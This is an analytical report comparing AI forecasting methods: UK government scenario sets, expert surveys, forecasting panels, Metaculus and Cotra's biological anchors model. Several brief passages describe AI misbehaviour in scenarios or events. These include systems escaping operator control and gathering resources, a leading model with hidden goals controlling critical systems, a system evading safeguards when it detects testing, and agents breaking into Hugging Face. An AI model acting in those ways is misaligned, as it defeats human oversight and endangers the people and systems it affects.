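|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
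| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are the scores in the scenario texts. An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access.

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work. In Slow Burn, there is a market correction, few firms integrate AI successfully, and job losses are mainly in junior roles. In Open Frontier, open-weight models nearly match the best private ones, so both businesses and criminals can adapt AI cheaply. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Attackers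 generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and gather resources.

AI reaches a higher level of capability in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. It can do most of a remote worker's tasks and complete projects that take an experienced person a month or longer. The two scenarios differ in how employers use it. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. About half of businesses use AI, unemployment is stable and wages rise. Allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to check who follows them. In Transformation Economy, most users depend on two American companies, and from 2029 British firms automate many remote jobs. Only half of the people replaced find new work. Unemployment and falling wages reduce spending enough to cancel almost all the expected growth.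 The AI mostly does what its operators want, so making AI safe does not prevent the economic damage.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, and the public gets versions about six months behind. The economy grows quickly while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and now controls critical systems. Officials dismiss warnings about it because the US is racing China.

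### What the office changed

The Government Office for Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint completely, since companies could keep finding new uses for existing models. It replaced the "Wild West" with Open Frontier and lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to make the scenario a clear case of slowing progress. It replaced AI Disrupts the Workforce with Transformation Economy and raised the score for use from 3 to 5, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it.

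The office merged the two most advanced scenarios into Take-Off and cut the safety score of the Knife's Edge scenario from 4 to 1. It added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, reversing its earlier decision to exclude favourable futures. The scores of the two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the range the office considered plausible had changed in three years.

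### Similar sets from other organisations

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI trajectories to 2030 in 2026. They differ only in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar range, from a slowdown or plateau to a dramatic acceleration. The UK set includes slow, steady and fast progress but no stall.

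The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by the pace of AI development and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. By late 2026 in the Plateau scenario, a shortage of good data and a "general investment drought" prevent companies from training ever-larger models.

The funding drought did not happen, and the big technology companies planned to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. The Centre never claimed that Plateau was likely, so this isn't a forecasting error in the usual sense. But anyone still using the scenario has to move its dates, and should ask whether a shortage of money could plausibly cause a slowdown now that AI companies earn so much more.

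### How a set that predicts nothing can fail

A set of scenarios helps officials prepare only if at least one resembles the real future and the set is not so broad that it would fit any future. Nobody can fully judge either UK set before 2030, but the first listed "key turning points" for 2025 that can already be checked. The office researched its earlier paper on AI risks from April to September 2023, so it wrote these turning points about two years ahead. The table shows one from each scenario.

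| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Global conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No: chips were scarce, but no war cut off the supply |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centre shortages push developers towards narrower systems | No: the leading companies kept building bigger data centres and more general models |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' AI products sell worldwide at competitive prices | Largely yes: the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January, and China came to lead in open-weight models |
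| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in architecture removes doubts about further progress | Partly: reasoning models brought large gains, but mainly through new training methods |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee and cause a brief financial crisis | No: outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% |

Events in 2025 therefore combined parts of the Wild West and Knife's Edge scenarios. By 2026, AI Disappoints was already out of date on AI's abilities. In that scenario, AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems in September 2026. The scenario has been more accurate about business so far. According to the Government Office for Science, only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

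A more serious gap is that no scenario in the first set combines powerful AI, held by a few companies, with low safety. Both scenarios with poor safety have the most open access, and all three with tightly controlled access score 4 or 5 for safety. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its best models private. An official who tested a policy against the five sets of scores would have looked for such incidents mainly among open models.

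The Government Office for Science had partly anticipated the danger. The text of the Knife's Edge scenario raises the possibility that a private system recognises when it is being tested and evades its safeguards, which seems inconsistent with a safety score of 4. Take-Off, which the office published a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, includes the missing combination. On this evidence, the first set partly failed, because its lowest level of capability was too low and it left out a combination that mattered within three years.

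Whether the first set was also too broad depends on how people read it. Five scores from 1 to 5 can be combined in 5⁵, or 3,125, ways, and the set describes only five of them. But the office says that the real future will probably contain elements of every scenario. A broader reading would therefore count a future as covered if each of its scores lies between the lowest and highest in the set. The scores for capability, access and safety can then take any of five values, the score for use any of four (2 to 5) and the score for cooperation any of three (1 to 3). That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3, or 1,500, combinations, 48% of the total. Even on this reading, the set excludes some futures, such as a world with strong international cooperation.

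The 2026 set excludes nothing by the same measure, because its scenarios run from 1 to 5 on all six scales. Augmented Growth alone raises the top of the cooperation range from 3 to 5. Only a future beyond the ends of the scales could surprise readers, such as a complete stall or much faster progress than in Take-Off, where AI surpasses experts in 2029. Lifland and colleagues think AI could surpass experts before 2028. Officials can work around this breadth by testing a policy against each scenario as a whole, since a plan can clearly fail in Transformation Economy even if the real future turns out to be a mixture of scenarios.

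### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

The Government Office for Science chose not to estimate how likely its five scenarios are. It argues that policymakers face deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve this. Giving a number might also imply knowledge that nobody has, or encourage ministers to ignore a future that has a 5% chance of happening but would have terrible consequences. Policymakers don't need to know which scenario is most likely if a policy works in all five.

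The design of the scenarios also makes it awkward to assign them probabilities. They overlap, and one can turn into another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. They also assume that the UK government does nothing new, which the office called implausible in the first set. A probability for Transformation Economy on that assumption would leave out the response that ministers are expected to make.

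But most policies cost money and help only in some futures. Suppose a retraining fund costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if AI displaced workers on a large scale, but nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 20%. The scenarios can help officials estimate the £5 billion, but not the chance. Two of the five have a displacement score of 4 or 5, but that share reflects only how the office chose its scenarios, so it does not mean the chance is 40%.

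People can also give scenarios implicit weights when a set has no probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for health and care was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This may be sensible, but in practice it gives the two slower futures no weight without anyone having to defend a probability. The office also makes forecasts without numerical probabilities, such as that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI.

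The case for giving probabilities is strongest for the pace of technical progress, because slowing, continuing and accelerating progress don't overlap and British policy has little effect on which one happens. The office could give a range of expert estimates for those three and leave out numbers for the social outcomes, which depend on decisions governments haven't made yet. Some forecasting panels already give probabilities for scenarios like these.

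## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A survey or forecasting panel puts the same question to hundreds or thousands of people and combines their answers into one date or probability. Individual mistakes partly cancel out, and repeating the question shows how opinion has changed. Mistakes that most of the group shares remain, and groups have often underestimated how well AI would score on tests.

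### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, which ran the scenario-writing workshops of 2021, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to consider what will be possible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

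| Survey | Researchers invited | Responses | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

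*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the first three dates. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year may differ from the one a typical respondent would give. If half the group thought there was a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half thought there was a 10% chance, the average would be 50%, although nobody had given that answer. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027.

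The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also found no shift towards earlier dates. Its respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but authors from the original two gave very similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the jump.

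Most of the people invited do not reply, and they may think differently from those who do. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers pay respondents and keep the invitation vague to reduce this problem. They also found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond. Those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents, so full participation might have produced a slightly earlier date. In the latest survey, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

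The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the only more recent survey, which the website Cybernews conducted among 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than outperforming every worker at every task.

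Researchers' views about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence have changed far less than their forecasts of when it will arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the arrival of such intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Most of these researchers therefore consider the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* possible but unlikely.

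### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. It counts an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and asks when every occupation will meet that definition. In 2023 the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. By December 2024 the answer was 2098, still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

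The date when AI outperforms people at every task and the date when it can take over every job should be close, because jobs consist of tasks. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, can do a surgeon's job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asked whether researchers really expected AI to be better than people at everything, including AI research, for several generations before it could take over every job.

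Grace and colleagues were surprised too and don't know what causes the gap. They consider several explanations:

- Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder.
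- Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may be predicting when employers will replace people, although the question asks only what will be feasible.

The date also depends on whether the survey asks for probabilities or years. Half the respondents get questions like "How likely is this within 20 years?" and the other half get questions like "In how many years will there be a 50% chance?" In 2023 the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence in 2057, and the second group's put it in 2040. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and the published date of 2047 depends on that weighting.

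The surveys are therefore better at showing changes in opinion than at giving a date. AI Impacts has used almost the same questions and the same mixture of wordings each time, so the wording can't explain the drop from 2060 to 2047. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combined both wordings.

### Nine milestones and what happened

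The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 people estimating each. The table includes seven of these and two from the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) gives the dates for the two 2016 tasks. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

| Task | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Result by autumn 2026 |
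|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | **Late:** robots that folded clothes in later demonstrations were slower than people |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | **Early:** chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | **Probably early:** coding agents can manage projects of this kind |
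| Download and fine-tune an open language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | **Probably early:** AI does similar work in machine learning tests |
| Write a song that listeners can't tell from a hit artist's new one | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | **Unresolved:** AI songs have reached the charts, which is a different test |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | **Unresolved:** no robot is known to have done it |
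| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | **Unresolved:** AI does much of the work, but people usually choose the question |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | **Probably early:** AI has settled open questions, though few results have been through a journal |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | **Unresolved:** OpenAI has made a claim that needs checking |

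The four tasks that came earlier than forecast, or probably did, involve text, code or mathematics, and the only one that came later is physical. Nine hand-picked tasks can't establish an overall hit rate. The definition of feasibility also makes it hard to prove that a task came late, because a laboratory with enough money might have been able to build a fast laundry robot in 2022 but chosen not to.

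Forecasts for such tasks changed much less than those for high-level machine intelligence. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The researchers seem to have changed their general expectations for AI without much changing their forecasts for most of the steps along the way.

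### The proofs claimed in autumn 2026

The survey's example of a famous unsolved problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians have solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a claim about another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The model behind the claim also wrote the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

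The computer-checkable proofs in these manuscripts are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem the manuscript claims to prove. If the statement leaves out a condition or defines a term too narrowly, a valid proof can establish something much easier than that theorem.

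Two of the October results are related to other Millennium problems but don't solve them. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and OpenAI's result rules out such zeros in only part of the area away from that line. The other result is a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for a family of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. The Next Web notes that this result did not follow the release's standard procedure.

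The Clay Institute's rules require a solution to be published and then allow at least two years for mathematicians to accept it, so the institute can't award a prize for the Navier–Stokes claim before late 2028. Experts might be convinced much sooner, but an announcement by the company that built the model only starts that process. If the claim holds up, AI will have reached the milestone about 24 years before the survey's date. OpenAI's October announcement refers to "future releases", as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, so mathematicians may soon have many more results to check.

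### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting other events, such as elections and wars. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held particular views about the distant future.

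By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
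| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on the rapid improvement of language models, so the errors are closer to a single misjudgement than to four independent ones.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change do well on such questions but are at a disadvantage in a field that is changing quickly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual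 forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat extending the current trend.

The forecasters overestimated how quickly green technology would improve, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines have to be built and paid for one by one, whereas a company can offer an improved language model to everyone almost immediately.

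Forecasters who did better on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP and its three scenarios

In 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who would answer new questions roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of them too. One early question described three scenarios for AI by 2030:

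| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Average expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A useful assistant that falls short of transforming society | 28% |
| Moderate | Between the other two | 49% |
| Rapid | Writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own | 23% |

*Introducing LEAP* gives the figures for the slow and rapid scenarios, and the moderate figure is the remainder. It presents them as the chance of each scenario, but a commenter objected that this misreported the answers. Experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and most of the others "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid", even though she saw no chance that the panel as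 a whole would judge progress to have been rapid. The figures therefore show how experts think opinion will be divided, and may differ considerably from the probabilities they would give if asked directly.

On other questions, the panel expected more from AI than the public did but much less than the heads of AI companies. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting AI to be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel was also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another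 quarter gave 30% or less.

The panel's AGI dates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are later than those of AI Impacts' respondents. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI exists when most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only at some later date.

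The panel, which includes superforecasters, also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, which scores people and AI systems on questions about the future. The institute published these forecasts in February 2026. Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, protested in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary made them sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. In July the institute announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters.

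That announcement may have been premature. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that in August no person or AI system had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. An AI could therefore nearly match the superforecasters on those questions by copying the price, which wouldn't show that it can forecast.

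In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so its medians react much faster than surveys. Two of its questions, both opened in 2020, are often quoted as dates for AGI:

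- **"Weakly general AI"** is a single system that can pass a conversation test, do well on a test of common-sense language and on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game fairly quickly.
- **The "first general AI system"** must survive a two-hour test by judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions, write difficult programs and assemble a model car.

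In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put the first general AI system about 50 years away, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). The median moved about ten years closer in spring 2022, when companies released several impressive models, and by November it was 2040, according to Max Roser's *AI timelines* (2023). Todd gives a median of 2031 for the winter of 2024–25. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032, slightly later despite AI's advances in between.

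The median for weakly general AI fell even faster in the spring of 2022, from roughly the early 2040s to the late 2020s. In July 2026, the median was August 23, 2028.

The definitions may partly explain this stability. AI can improve greatly at programming and mathematics without being able to assemble a model car, and someone also has to run all the tests on one system. Companies have little reason to train a leading model on an old video game just to settle a Metaculus question. These dates are therefore a weaker guide to when AI will change the world than their prominence suggests.

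### Whether the long-term dates are wrong

Groups had several reasons to underestimate test results. In 2022 they had only a short history to extrapolate from, and the MATH results in Steinhardt's contest had surprised even people who followed AI closely. AI companies also train their models to do well on prominent tests, so models can progress faster on these than on similar tasks that nobody measures. The reasoning models that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 relied on training methods that hardly anyone had tried at that scale at the time of the tournament.

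Underestimation isn't inevitable, since the people who answered AI Digest's survey about 2025 were about right on most benchmarks, as Epoch AI found.

The strongest reason to think the long-term dates are too late is that they keep moving earlier. Someone who moves their forecast earlier every time should have chosen an earlier date to begin with, but the trend doesn't establish how much earlier. In December 2024, AI Impacts' date was about 17 years away. If it kept moving at the pace of 2023–24, it would match the current date in early 2028. At the average pace since 2016, that would happen around 2030, and at the pace of 2016–22, around 2039. Such a trend can also stop, as it did on Metaculus.

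Test scores can also mislead in the other direction, because high-level machine intelligence requires machines to be better than humans at every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If robots can't wire a house until 2040, an AI that solves every mathematics problem in 2026 won't bring that date forward unless it also helps engineers build better robots. The tournament's forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture show that people can overestimate how fast physical technology improves.

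The early results in mathematics still contradict some of the reasoning behind the researchers' forecasts. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take longer to prove publishable theorems and solve famous unsolved problems than to do any of the other 37 tasks. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. Construction work and surgery may well take until the 2040s to automate, but then the researchers would be right about the date for a different reason from the one many of them gave.

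## Biological anchors, a long-term forecast made in 2020

Survey respondents rarely show how they arrived at a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, whose one-year forecasts came up earlier, tried to calculate a date decades ahead. She wrote her report of more than 200 pages while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. When she announced it that September in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

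Cotra wanted to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old but worked well only once researchers had enough computing power, so she treated it as the main obstacle. She therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model, and when a company could afford that much.

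### Six guesses at the computation required

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation it had taken to produce a brain. She made six estimates, called biological anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right. The table follows Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), and its figures are for the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
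|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain learns from examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but each example lasts 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
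| Long horizon | The same, but each example lasts 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Her first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁷ operations, which she raised because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She still gave this anchor little weight, since it implied a substantial chance that the largest game-playing systems of the time had already used enough computation to be transformative.

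The three horizon anchors depend on how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, the answer comes at once. For running a company, it may take years. The computation needed for training is

operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

Suppose a model performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts 100 seconds, training takes 10³² operations. If each lasts 10⁷ seconds, about four months, it takes 10³⁷. Cotra considered this length, called the horizon, the largest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

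### When a company can afford it

Let *S* be the money that the largest project spends on training in year *t*, *H* the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* the algorithmic gain, meaning how many times less computation a task needs than it did in 2020. If *R* is the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

*S*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) ≥ *R*.

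Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years, levelling off after growing by six orders of magnitude. Spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

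Here is a simplified example for the medium-horizon anchor, with *R* at 3 × 10³⁴. It assumes that the largest project spends $1 billion in 2025, uses Cotra's growth rates for spending and hardware, and ignores her upper limits. The two versions differ only in how fast algorithms have improved since 2020.

| Year | Spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithmic gain at 30% a year | Product | Algorithmic gain at 200% a year | Product |
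|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 243 | 9.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2033 | $16 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 30 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 million | 9.4 × 10³⁴ |
| 2044 | $720 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 540 | 3.05 × 10³⁴ | – | – |

If algorithmic efficiency grows by 30% a year, it gains about 1.1 orders of magnitude in ten years (10 × log₁₀ 1.3), and the forecast reaches the requirement in 2044. If it grows by 200% a year, it triples annually and gains about 4.8 orders of magnitude in ten years (10 × log₁₀ 3), and the forecast reaches the requirement in 2033, 11 years earlier.

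Correcting the speed of algorithmic progress changes the forecast little unless one also raises the limit on that progress. For this anchor, Cotra thought algorithms could become at most about 1,000 times more efficient than in 2020, even by 2100. Improving at 200% a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years. If progress then stopped, the second version would reach the requirement in 2043, only one year before the first.

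Cotra's full calculation used a wide range of values around each anchor. For each year, she added up the probabilities of all the requirements that a company could afford by then.

### From 2050 to 2040, and earlier

| By the end of | Affordable, according to the 2020 calculation | Cotra's own estimate in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 17% | 35% |
| 2040 | About 26% (interpolated) | 50% |
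| 2050 | 47% | 60% |

The columns measure slightly different things, because a company that can afford to train a model may not do so immediately. But Cotra's own estimates in 2020 were close to the calculated ones. She gave a probability of about 15% by 2036 and rounded the calculated median of 2052 to 2050. She thought the calculated probabilities were too high for the early years, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the later years, because researchers might by then have found another route.

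Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median ten years earlier. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research. She had earlier imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

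This also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected transformative AI to need the ability to learn new skills quickly, which would probably require long, expensive training. Coding models could speed up AI research without that ability. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At the slower pace in the example above, a factor of ten corresponds to about two and a half years.

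She later gave a weaker milestone than transformative AI roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Those probabilities are about five times the ones in her 2020 calculation for the same dates, partly because the milestone is weaker. Her statements in 2026, such as her January forecast about companies dismissing their technical staff, were mostly about the automation of AI research.

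### Davidson's model adds automated research

In Cotra's 2020 calculation, AI doesn't help to build better AI. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept her framework and her estimates of the computation required, but in his model AI gradually takes over tasks in software research, chip design and the wider economy. This speeds up research and makes the economy richer, so companies can spend more on the next training run.

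He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that this would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. If human investment alone added half an order of magnitude a year, the transition would take eight years. His full model, in which AI also speeds up AI progress, gave five years with his best-guess inputs and a median of three years when he drew the inputs from ranges.

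Davidson's median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gave for Cotra's method. Automated research was one reason for the difference. Davidson also assumed that companies could spend more on the largest training run, and that they could make up for weaker models by running them with enormous amounts of computing power.

### How the inputs have fared

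In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices but far off on algorithms, which had improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had forecast. He relied on a comparison with Epoch AI's data made by John Crox, who had rerun Davidson's model in *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025).

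| Input | Cotra's assumption, as yearly growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 times after 2025, faster before | About 2.5 times |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35–1.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3 times | About 3 times |
| All inputs together | About 2.4 times | 11–12 times |

The verdict seems fair on hardware prices but is rather generous on spending. Cotra was one of the few people who foresaw the spending boom of the early 2020s, but she expected it to slow after 2025, and so far it hasn't. Training runs have also become longer, which she didn't model. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 understate total growth, and algorithms account for only a little over half of the shortfall (measured in orders of magnitude).

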